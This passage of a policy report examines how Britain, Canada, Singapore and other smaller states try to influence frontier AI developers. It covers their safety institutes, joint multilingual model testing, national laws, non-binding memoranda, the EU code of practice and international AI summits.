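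If developers stopped cooperating altogether, the institute could still test open-weight models, which anyone can download. It found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Britain would still learn what frontier models can do, but about half a year late, by which time criminals could download models with the same abilities. It would also learn nothing about the safeguards on the closed models that most people use.

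## Safety institutes in Canada and Singapore, and joint testing between countries

Canada's and Singapore's safety institutes have much smaller budgets than Britain's, so they are a better test of whether a country can gain influence through expertise and trust alone. No frontier developer has publicly said that it gives either institute a model before release.

### The Canadian institute

The Canadian government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute is part of the industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. The department's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for the minister to use in Parliament, describes two streams of research. In one, CIFAR, a research organisation, gives grants to academics. In the other, the National Research Council carries out projects for the government, 13 so far, on subjects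 such as detecting deepfakes and the risks of autonomous AI agents. Because people outside the institute do so much of the work, no staff figure is directly comparable with Britain's.

CIFAR received C$27 million for its part. In 2025 it awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects, about C$200,000 each, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). One project tested the reliability of 11 leading AI models, and others dealt with disinformation and companion chatbots. When the institute opened, da Mota and Cass-Beggs (2024) asked in *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch* whether it would put the most serious risks of future models first. Judging by the first year's grants, it mostly did not, since many address existing harms, such as fake evidence in court. An exception is a C$1 million partnership with the British institute to fund research on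 alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.

*Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, lists the evaluation of advanced models as a core activity. But at the institute's launch, a senior official told The Logic, a Canadian business news site, that the government had not decided whether to seek access to models before release. The only developer agreement in the briefing note is with Cohere, whose models are less capable than frontier models. In June 2026, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* promised another C$50 million to expand the institute, partly for "transparent evaluations of AI models", and said that Canada would work with frontier companies. It did not say what Canada would offer those companies for their models.

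### OpenAI after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Canada got more from a frontier developer by threatening it. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had earlier banned her from ChatGPT over disturbing conversations but had not told the police. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, summoned the company's safety team to Ottawa. He later told OpenAI it must "protect our children or the hammer comes down", according to Karadeglija (2026), *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*.

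OpenAI promised a direct contact for the federal police, a report on its new systems for identifying dangerous users, and better help for people in distress. By April, Solomon said, the Canadian institute had access to all of the company's "protocols" and was writing a report on them.

This is closer to safety leverage than anything in the institute's research programme, but the minister's threat was probably only part of the reason for OpenAI's promises. The company also faced public anger and the prospect of a huge lawsuit, and it had already tightened some of its rules. The Logic reports that OpenAI said its new protocols would have led it to alert the police about the killer's messages.

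Canada's research talent seems to have had little to do with OpenAI's promises. Another country with many ChatGPT users and a credible threat of new laws might have obtained the same ones. The promises also concern how OpenAI handles dangerous customers, and do not let officials test an unreleased model for its ability to build weapons.

### What Singapore, Taiwan and Israel have

Singapore made an existing body, Nanyang Technological University's Digital Trust Centre, its AI safety institute. The university's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024) dates the decision to 22 May 2024. The centre has a S$50 million government grant that began in October 2022. The grant is worth about as much as Canada's original C$50 million, but it funds all the centre's work on trust in digital technology, so the institute's own budget must be smaller.

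The institute works on testing, safer model design, the reliability of AI-generated content, and policy. Singapore's best-known work concerns languages and cultures that American developers know less well. In late 2024 its digital regulator, IMDA, invited people from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four language models, including Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. The developers took part voluntarily, but the models were already publicly available.

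Taiwan's evaluation centre checks AI products for qualities such as accuracy, fairness and privacy, so it is closer to a product-testing laboratory than to the British institute. Israel was not a founding member of the international network of safety institutes and has relied on its existing regulators and national cyber agency.

Irregular, a private Israeli company founded in 2023 as Pattern Labs, has tested the hacking abilities of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and its findings appear in both companies' safety documents. Its work suggests that experts in a small country can gain access to frontier models if they have skills developers need. But the customer decides what Irregular tests, and the Israeli government gains no say over whether a model is released.

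### The network's joint tests

The institutes of nine countries and the European Union formed an international network in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which does not include the word "safety". Its members have run joint tests to find out whether institutes in different countries can get comparable results when they examine the same model.

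| Exercise | Leaders | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, keeping to the facts in a supplied text, and use of several languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Five kinds of harmful request in ten languages |
| July 2025 | Singapore and UK | A mix of open and closed models | Leaks of sensitive data, fraud and hacking by AI agents |

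In the first exercise, the testers found that small differences in method could change a model's score. An institute might, for example, word a question differently or allow the model a longer answer. This matters because a government that wants to challenge a developer's safety claims needs results that another laboratory can reproduce.

Eight countries and the EU took part in the second exercise. They translated over 6,000 prompts, with Canada contributing Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. They then tested whether the models refused requests related to violent crime, other crime, privacy and intellectual property, and whether they resisted jailbreak attempts. The models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English. Another AI model also graded the answers, but it did not always agree with human reviewers.

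If the testers divided the 6,000 prompts evenly among nine languages other than English and five kinds of harm, each combination got only about 130. With a true failure rate of 10%, chance alone could produce a measured rate between roughly 5% and 15%. The testers could therefore detect a large gap between English and Telugu, but probably could not rank ten languages reliably for each kind of harm.

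The same nine participants ran the third exercise. They focused more on how to test agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, than on how well any particular model did. An agent can fail at a fraud task because it refuses to cheat or because it cannot use the software, and a simple score may not show which.

There is no public sign that Meta, Mistral or Google changed a model because of these tests. The models in the first two exercises had already been public for months, so the results could not have delayed their release. The United States, whose government has the most authority over frontier developers, helped lead the first exercise but did not take part in the next two.

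Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample of middle powers lacks the power to act on its findings. They also cite a more hopeful account, in which voluntary practices gradually become shared standards and then market expectations that work much like regulation. The joint tests could be an early step in that process. For example, a bank in Singapore might ask for a model's safety results in Malay before buying it, and a developer that wanted the contract would have to respond. The tests have made such a request more practical, but customers would still have to make it.

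### Evaluation guidance and the agreement with Britain

Britain had promised best practice on evaluating models for the institutes' July 2026 meeting. Canada's institute published its own advice in its first blog post, dated 8 July and listed on Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* page. The post covers what evaluators should report so that others can understand and trust their results. A claim that a model "passed" a safety test means little unless readers know which version the testers used, how many attempts they made and whether the model's safeguards were switched on. Neither institute can make a developer follow its advice.

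On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI safety that dates from May 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes work on compatible standards, more information sharing, and regular exchanges about what frontier models can do. The governments promise only to explore the more ambitious ideas of staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The announcement mentions no new money and no access to models.

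The most useful part for Canada may be the plan to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes. Britain tests many frontier models before release and Canada apparently tests none, so Canada could learn about a model's dangerous ability months earlier from British officials than from its own research. How much Britain may pass on depends on its agreements with developers, and the full terms of those agreements are secret. Canada would also share Britain's main weakness, because both countries would lose this information if a developer stopped giving models to the British institute.

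Singapore is outside the Five Eyes, so it has to build such relationships through the network or one government at a time. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* says that its institute was discussing joint research with the British and American institutes. The Singaporean institute's leading role in all three exercises suggests that other institutes value its work, even though it has little privileged access to share.

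### Bengio's report and the Singapore Consensus

Smaller countries exert some of their influence through individual scientists. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on what advanced AI can do, the risks it poses and how to reduce them. Britain commissioned it after its 2023 summit, and about 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. About 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers. The United States did not back the second edition, published in February 2026.

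Bengio's report does not recommend policies, which helps many governments support it but makes its effects hard to trace. The best evidence that it influenced rules comes from California, where a group of experts convened by the governor cited it in a 2025 study of frontier AI. Legislators drew on that study when they wrote the state's law on frontier models. The group also used many other sources, so the law might have looked much the same without the report.

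Bengio contributed more directly to European rules by chairing one of the working groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Leading developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. A Canadian resident had helped write safety commitments for American companies, but they signed because the EU had a law behind the code and a large market, neither of which Canada supplied.

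Asked in September 2026 whether Canada was leading international efforts on AI safety, Solomon cited a C$150 million investment in Bengio's work on safer AI, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (2026). That is three times the institute's original budget. Bengio wants to build systems that estimate what is true without pursuing goals of their own, and that could also check the actions of less trustworthy AI. If this works, developers might adopt it without government pressure. That would be an unusual kind of influence for a host country, since Canada would benefit most by giving the method away.

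The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of a conference in April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended, including researchers from American frontier labs and leading Chinese universities. They agreed on research priorities in three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. They also looked for work that rivals could share without giving away a commercial or military advantage, as competing aircraft makers share information about accidents.

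Singapore was a good host for this meeting because researchers from both great powers could attend without appearing to join the other side. But no developer or government is publicly known to have changed a rule because of the document. Participants agreed on what scientists should study, which is much easier than agreeing on what companies must do before releasing a model. A funding agency may have used the document to choose projects. That would be real influence, but it would take years to affect a product.

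### Could a trusted state certify AI for both great powers?

*Brokerage in the Black Box*, by Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics, presents a theory of how countries like Singapore could turn such trust into power. It starts from the premise that it is hard to know why an AI model behaves as it does. Even someone with all of a model's weights may be unable to trace the cause of a particular answer, and different methods of explaining the same answer can contradict one another. Companies and governments also have commercial and military reasons to keep their models secret.

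Regulators therefore have to rely on procedures such as audits, certificates and required disclosures. The paper gives the example of medicines, which regulators approve based on trials without always knowing exactly how the drugs work. Relying on such procedures gives power to whoever runs the checks. The United States and China cannot reliably verify each other's claims about AI, so a technically able state that both trust could do it for them, and could then influence the rules that both follow.

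The paper develops this theory through case studies of three "technological swing states". It traces how each government acted over time and uses network theory to interpret their positions qualitatively.

| Country | Strategy | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Delay commitments and keep ties with both sides | American waivers for Korean chip factories in China |
| Singapore | Cooperate with each power on chosen issues | Its AI governance framework, cloud data centres and undersea cables |
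| India | Reframe the debate so that others adopt its terms | Emphasis on development at the 2023 G20 summit |

South Korea got the most tangible benefit, a trade concession that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying American equipment to their Chinese plants without a separate licence for each shipment. But at the end of 2025 the United States replaced these standing waivers with annual approvals. The evidence from Singapore shows that companies and neighbouring countries find its frameworks useful. The evidence from India concerns the wording of international declarations.

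No great power accepts a certificate about its rival's AI in any of the three cases, and there is no known example elsewhere. The paper describes its three selected cases as only a start and does not claim to offer a full causal theory. It also leaves out Canada and gives little attention to companies, which matter a great deal because they hold the models a certifier would need to examine.

The closest AI has come to countries accepting each other's test results is a 2023 exercise in which Singapore and the American standards agency, NIST, mapped Singapore's AI Verify testing framework onto NIST's guide to managing AI risks. Companies can use the mapping to avoid duplicating work, but it does not oblige American officials to accept Singaporean test results. China did not take part.

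Outside AI, the United States recognises security evaluations of ordinary IT products by Singapore and other members of the Common Criteria arrangement. China is not a member, and automatic recognition covers only fairly modest levels of scrutiny. So a great power will accept a small country's evaluations when the test is standardised and the stakes are low.

Britain's experience with Huawei is less encouraging. From 2010, staff at a centre in Oxfordshire examined the Chinese company's telecoms equipment and source code, and a board led by British cyber officials later supervised their work. American officials still pressed Britain to exclude Huawei from its 5G networks. In 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's supply of chips, and Britain then banned the company's new 5G equipment, partly because the change of chips would make it harder to judge whether the equipment was secure. Years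 of inspection by a close ally did not resolve American concerns, although the centre had itself reported serious flaws and offered only limited assurance.

A certifier of frontier AI would need technical skill, access to the models and the trust of both the United States and China. Britain has the first two, with interruptions, but China would find Britain hard to accept because of its intelligence ties to the United States. Singapore is better placed to win the trust of both, though signing Pax Silica may have cost it some of China's confidence, and it lacks early access to American or Chinese models. A government that needs American permission to buy its chips may also struggle to convince China that it would report an American violation.

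Chinese models are easier for Singapore to access than American ones, because several of the best have open weights that Singapore can download and test without permission. American frontier models are mostly closed, so their developers would have to agree to testing, probably with Washington's approval. Even then, a certificate would cover only the models Singapore had seen, and the United States and China would each worry most about the models the other was withholding.

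## What host-country law requires of AI developers

Canada's and Singapore's institutes, like Britain's, see only what developers choose to show them. A law could make this disclosure mandatory, and a country that hosts a developer should be able to enforce such a law more easily than other countries. The five host countries have written a good deal about general-purpose AI, but very little of it is binding.

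### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Schwab and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched the statutes, decrees, official guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions, including all five hosts. They looked for rules on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, banning dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents.

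A document counted if it defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or if its provisions dealt with risks specific to such systems. For each relevant section, the researchers recorded who had the duty, when it applied and whether it was binding. In most AI policy trackers, a country with no rule looks the same as a country that nobody checked. The researchers recorded that a country had no rule only after they had finished the same search everywhere and an outside expert had reviewed the results and knew of nothing to add. Where they could not finish the search, they marked the coverage as uncertain.

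The search produced 101 documents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions cover at least three of the four areas, though that count includes Chile, whose provisions all come from proposals. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the European Union legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

In the host-country entries below, "general" means that the strongest document covers AI across the economy, and "sector" means that it covers only a particular industry or use.

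| Host | Risk assessment | Evaluation | Bans and monitoring | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | General | General | General | None |
| Israel | None | General | General | General |
| Singapore | General | General | General | General |
| Taiwan | General | General | Sector | None |
| UK | Sector | General | Sector | Sector |

Singapore's full row shows that its rules cover many topics, but it doesn't measure how strong they are. None of the five hosts has a binding provision on risk assessment, and none defines general-purpose AI in binding law. Britain has ten provisions that assign risk assessment to a public body, about a third of all such provisions in the sample. None of them applies specifically to the stage before a model's release, when a developer can still fix a problem easily.

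The researchers based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, so the EU was likely to score well. They also had to use AI-assisted translation for Hebrew documents. For host countries, the study's most important omissions are voluntary commitments and national-security law. It therefore misses both the British institute's agreements with developers and most of the laws Britain could use to give DeepMind orders.

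### What Britain could order DeepMind to do

In November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British law on AI safety in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). These include the lack of any statutory power to get access to a model and of any power to stop its deployment. To test the next Gemini model before its release, and hold it back if the testers found a serious problem, ministers would have to rely on laws that Parliament wrote for other purposes.

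| Law | Main power | Does it reach models or weights? | Known use on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Block, undo or set conditions on a deal | Yes, if someone gains control of them | Stopped a licence of machine-vision technology in 2022 |
| Export Control Act 2002 | Require licences for exports | Only if ministers list them and they leave Britain | None known against a frontier developer |
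| Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | Give secret notices to communications companies | Probably not | Notices are secret |
| Company law | Demand documents and investigate misconduct | Company records about them | None known against DeepMind |

Britain's investment law goes furthest. It covers companies and assets such as source code and algorithms, including assets abroad if the owner uses them to supply goods or services to people in Britain. Model weights would presumably qualify. Ministers can impose any conditions they consider necessary and proportionate to protect national security, which might include outside testing. The maximum fine is 5% of a company's worldwide turnover, which would be about $17.5 billion for Alphabet based on its 2024 revenue.

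But ministers can use this power only when someone acquires a company or an asset. The law covers deals only from November 2020 onward, so ministers cannot review Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind. Training a model, releasing it or moving a lab's managers to California is not an acquisition. If Google transferred the rights to a model from its London company to an American one, ministers could argue that the American company had gained control of an asset, though Google would no doubt reply that Alphabet already controlled it.

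Ministers have used the law against smaller targets. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its machine-vision technology to a Beijing company and made the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia sell most of its stake in a Welsh factory. No minister is publicly known to have used the law to impose a safety test on an AI model.

Export control would give ministers a more regular say. They can add a technology to the control list if exporting it might threaten British security, and they can attach conditions to licences. The 2025 lists had no entry for the weights of general-purpose models. An entry for them would cover weights sent from London to California, but not weights that Google trained and stored in the United States. A broader entry that also covered research knowledge would require a licence for much of the daily contact between DeepMind's offices, which would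 give Google a strong reason to move the work.

The other laws are weaker. Under the Investigatory Powers Act, the government can order communications companies to help it obtain people's data, which has little to do with testing a model. The National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to steal trade secrets for a foreign power, which helps protect DeepMind's weights from spies but gives ministers no control over DeepMind. Company law lets officials demand records from DeepMind's British company, but its owner can still replace the directors.

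In the best-known British ruling on DeepMind's work, the privacy regulator found in 2017 that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had broken data protection law by giving DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. The regulator ruled against the trust rather than DeepMind, even though DeepMind was also based in London.

In an emergency, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers very broad powers to make regulations lasting up to 30 days at a time. Governments did not use the Act even during the pandemic, and a dangerous model might not count as an emergency until it had done harm. Some peers have asked for a clearer power, an "AI kill switch" to shut down dangerous systems, according to Kelly (2026) in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. A British order could switch off a service in Britain, but an American company would still hold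 copies of the model elsewhere.

### How Alphabet could respond

Apple's dispute with Britain over encryption is a good guide to what Google might do. In early 2025 the Home Office reportedly ordered Apple to give British agencies a way into its customers' encrypted backups. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption from British customers and challenged the order before a tribunal. American officials backed Apple, and in August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had dropped its demand. Two months later, newspapers reported that Britain had issued a new order covering only British users.

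Google could likewise delay Gemini in Britain, go to court and ask Washington for help. It could also move more of DeepMind's work abroad, a threat Apple could not make to the same extent because it did not develop its main products in London. Each move would have a downside for Google, since British customers would complain, some researchers would leave rather than emigrate, and a court might uphold the order. But Google could make much of this response gradually, before ministers finished drafting the order.

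Hosting an AI lab gives a government advantages that it would lack as only a customer. British officials can search a London office under a warrant, question its staff and enforce a court order against a British company's property. Doing the same to OpenAI's US headquarters would be much harder. But a law on what companies may sell in Britain would apply to OpenAI and DeepMind alike, and its force would depend on the size of the British market rather than on who had an office there.

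Britain has relied on diplomacy for access even to models from DeepMind, which is based in London. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) confirmed that the AI Security Institute was evaluating DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon. He attributed the institute's continued access to new models to talks with the laboratories and the American government, and did not mention any legal power over DeepMind.

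### Memoranda in place of duties

In 2025 the government signed memoranda of understanding with three frontier developers. The memoranda are public and state what each side hopes to do, but they have no legal force. They mention the institute's work but are separate from its testing arrangements.

| Developer and date | What the company offered | What the government offered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Data on how people use AI at work, and research with the institute | To explore using Claude in public services |
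| OpenAI, July 2025 | To explore investment in data centres, and to share more technical information with the institute | To explore uses in areas such as justice, defence and education |
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Priority access for British scientists to its research tools, an automated laboratory, and safety research with the institute | To explore uses in public services and education |

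The government was offering these companies a chance to win a large customer, and in January 2026 it chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for its main website. On safety, Britain got more research and information. DeepMind, for example, agreed to work with the institute on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. That research may prove valuable, but DeepMind had good reasons of its own to do it.

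None of the memoranda gives Britain a right to delay a release, or any remedy if a company changes its plans. OpenAI's memorandum referred to investing in British infrastructure, but Britain could not enforce this when the company paused its main British data-centre project nine months later. Nor did Google break any enforceable promise when it moved the leadership of Gemini to California within a year of signing.

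A memorandum can still be useful to a government that has something to offer the developer. A minister could have made a large contract conditional on early access to models, which would have needed no new law and given the developer a reason to comply. But the published texts describe public-sector work and safety research as separate projects, so a company that neglected one would not automatically lose the other.

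### The British bill that never arrived

Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. That September, the government was drafting a bill whose main provisions would have made the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turned the safety institute into a body at arm's length from ministers, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024).

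The commitments came from the Seoul summit, where 16 companies promised to assess the risks of their models, set limits on the risk they would accept and explain how they would stay within them. If the bill had become law by March 2025, the dispute over whether Google broke its commitments on Gemini 2.5 Pro could have gone to a regulator instead of ending in an open letter.

No such bill has reached Parliament. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it partly to stay in line with the new Trump administration. In a Lords debate in June 2026, one peer complained that waiting had produced "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action" (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that by October ministers were still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they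 should cover.

The government then took a less direct route. On 19 October it tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as energy and drinking water. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets it much more broadly. In her reading, a developer anywhere in the world could fall under the bill as a critical supplier if, say, a British energy company used its model, and ministers could then inspect the developer, require tests and penalise it for refusing.

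Both descriptions could be right, because the government plans to settle the details in later regulations, after consulting industry. Smith describes the most that ministers could do with the clause, while the official summary describes what they say they want. If her reading is correct, this would be the strongest British power over frontier models, and it would not depend on DeepMind being based in Britain. The MPs' list of gaps, published a month later, still included access to models.

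On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected any law on frontier AI. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away. His main worry, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026), was that Britain would pass a law and then find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". He also opposed compulsory independent testing before release. Officials feared that the institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

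Reynolds's argument assumes that Britain has little bargaining power. Some evidence supports him, since Anthropic left the British institute out of its tests in September even though no British law had provoked it. But that episode also weakens his case, because it shows that Britain can lose access even when it stays friendly and relies on voluntary cooperation. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee of MPs, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

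South Korea has already passed a law similar to the one Reynolds argued no single country could pass. Schwab and colleagues found that its AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers across the economy to assess and manage risk. The largest fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A developer would be unlikely to leave South Korea over such light penalties. The law therefore shows that one country can legislate, but not that it could impose a costly duty without developers leaving.

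### Canada's abandoned act

Canada got further than Britain in legislating on AI before it stopped. In June 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. It would also have let a minister order a company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. British MPs were still asking for such a power four years later. In 2023 the Canadian government proposed extra duties for general-purpose systems.

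Critics complained that Canada's AI bill left too much to later regulations and that the government had consulted too few people. The bill died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament. It had already been stuck in committee for more than a year, so American pressure was not the cause. Evan Solomon, who became AI minister that May, said that Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation.

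When Solomon threatened OpenAI with "the hammer" after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, he had no AI law to use. He was threatening that Parliament would write one. The threat may have been more believable because Canada had already drafted an act, and the public anger gave legislators a reason to return to it.

### Whether one market's rules change products everywhere

A small country might not need its own law if a larger market's rules improved the product for everyone. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect", because companies often apply European rules worldwide. The effect depends on companies wanting to stay in the European market and finding it cheaper to sell one product everywhere than to make a separate version for Europe.

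Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether the EU's AI Act will lead developers to follow its rules outside Europe. They attribute one side to Christoph (2026), who compares the Act with the EU's data-protection law. Companies rebuilt the systems in which they stored and processed personal data to comply with the earlier law, and then had little reason to keep weaker systems running elsewhere. In this argument, an AI developer can instead sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the extra documents, because separate paperwork costs little compared with building the model.

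The opposing argument, attributed to Iradukunda (2025), is that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI would become the worldwide minimum for the companies that signed it, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and customising a model for each market would be expensive. Christoph accepts a version of this argument for frontier models, if European rules come early enough and require changes to the model. The two sides therefore disagree more about what the code makes developers do than about the theory.

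Whether a developer limits a legally required measure to one market probably depends on the measure. A developer can send a risk report only to Brussels, or block a feature for users in one country. But removing dangerous biological material from the training data only for Europe would require training a second model. Security is also hard to limit to one region, because a thief who steals the weights from an American data centre gets the same model that Europeans use. Testing falls in between, because a flaw found for the European regulator exists everywhere, but the developer could fix it with a filter only on European accounts.

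### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

The European Commission published the code in July 2025. By signing its safety chapter, developers of the most powerful models agree to assess risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, use outside evaluators in many cases, protect model weights and report serious incidents. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

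The code has limited legal force. Schwab and colleagues explain that signing it does not give a company a formal presumption of compliance with the AI Act, and that a 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to make a code generally valid. Meta must still obey the Act, but it can try to show its compliance by other means.

Some behaviour fits the worldwide-standard theory. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, signed the safety chapter at the end of that month, and published a public report in August. The timing suggests that signing may have prompted the report, but researchers at rival laboratories were also publicly criticising xAI. Developers' other safety documents are also hard to attribute to Europe, because California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for California,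 which is consistent with developers being able to split paperwork by market.

Companies have also varied their products by jurisdiction. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, denied companies and individuals based in the EU the right to use its image-reading models. In January 2026, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X, the social network that runs Grok, after users had Grok edit photographs of real people to undress them. Within days, under pressure from several governments, X stopped Grok's account from making such edits for users worldwide. It also blocked the creation of similar images, but only where they were illegal.

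The broadest figures come from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group. Smith reports that it found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. She blames regulation. But Britain has no law on frontier AI, so most of its 7% must have another cause, perhaps privacy law or the order in which companies usually launch products. Only the difference of four percentage points between Britain and the EU could reflect rules that the EU has and Britain lacks, and those include competition law as well as the AI Act. About nine in ten releases reached the EU on time, which does not support the fear that a binding law drives developers away.

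These figures also do not measure whether European law made models safer. Developers give the Commission their most detailed safety reports in confidence, so outsiders cannot see whether a company changed a model to satisfy the Commission. The clearest case in 2026 of one government changing a frontier product for users everywhere was in the United States, where Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 to get the export controls lifted.

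European law is also hard to apply to a model that its developer does not sell in Europe, because the AI Act's duties generally begin when a company puts a model on the European market. The Act was therefore little help to the EU in the case of Mythos, which Anthropic let Britain's institute test about two months before it offered the EU access.

### American pressure on enforcement

The Trump administration opposed European rules on American technology companies from its first weeks. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance criticised them at a summit in Paris, and the president threatened tariffs against countries whose regulations burdened American firms. In April the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft AI code of practice. The Commission published the code anyway, about two months after its original deadline, and said in July that it would not pause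 the AI Act.

That November it proposed to delay much of the Act after all. The amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but left the duties on general-purpose models in place. American pressure may have contributed, though European companies wanted a delay too. Dozens of chief executives had asked for a two-year pause, including those of Mistral, Airbus and ASML, the company that gives the Netherlands its best claim to influence over AI.

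Britain had no AI law but felt similar pressure. In December 2025 the United States suspended work on a technology agreement it had signed with Britain three months earlier. It had wider trade complaints, including about Britain's tax on large digital companies. A minister who proposed compulsory model testing would have to expect a similar response, whatever the developers thought.

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, doubts that the EU will ever enforce its code against a frontier developer when it matters. He considers the safety chapter effectively drafted, but expects a developer that finds a requirement too burdensome to ask the American government for help. He also questions how much the code adds to California's law. His prediction fits what happened to Britain's demand on Apple, but it fits the code's record less well, because the main safety duties have so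 far survived American objections.

The Commission gained its full powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand access to a model to evaluate it, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict or recall the model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Four months is too short a time to judge how it will use these powers. A real test would be an order that delayed an important American model, because the developer would otherwise have little to gain by involving Washington.

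Even if the EU succeeded in regulating AI developers, the host countries would find it hard to do the same individually. Britain, Canada, Taiwan, Israel and Singapore together have about 150 million people, compared with about 450 million in the EU, so a developer would give up much less by leaving any one of them than by leaving the EU.

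## What summits and joint declarations have produced

Host countries have found it easier to bring governments and companies together than to pass laws. Since 2023, Britain, South Korea, France and India have hosted large international meetings on AI, and in November 2026 France gathered signatures for a separate declaration. None of the resulting texts is legally binding, so the best way to judge them is by what developers did afterwards.

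| Event | Convener | Signatories | Main promises | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | UK | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Cooperation on frontier risks, a scientific report and, from a smaller group, government testing before release | British and American institutes, Bengio's report, slow access to models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and the UK | Ten countries, including the US but not China, and the EU; 16 companies, later 20 | Companies to publish safety frameworks | Twelve frameworks by March 2025 |
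| Paris, February 2025 | France | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or UK | Open and inclusive AI | No new safety duties for developers |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | Dozens of countries, including the US and China | Wider access to AI and voluntary cooperation | No known change in how developers test or release models |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | France | Six countries and ten companies, without the US or China | Some outside testing, early warnings and shutdowns | Too early to tell |

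Every country at Bletchley supported the scientific report, but only some joined the companies in agreeing to government testing of models before release, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). China was not one of them. Participants also discussed making developers prove that a model is safe before releasing it. Several expected that voluntary commitments would need a legal footing "in due course", but three years later Britain has not given them one.

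The Paris summit shows how easily a new host can change a summit's focus. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh describes how France turned a meeting about safety into one about investment. Organisations that wanted to present company safety frameworks had to hire hotel rooms around the city. The US reportedly insisted that the final statement leave out existential risk, then refused to sign it. Britain also refused, complaining that the text was too vague about global governance and avoided the harder questions of national security.

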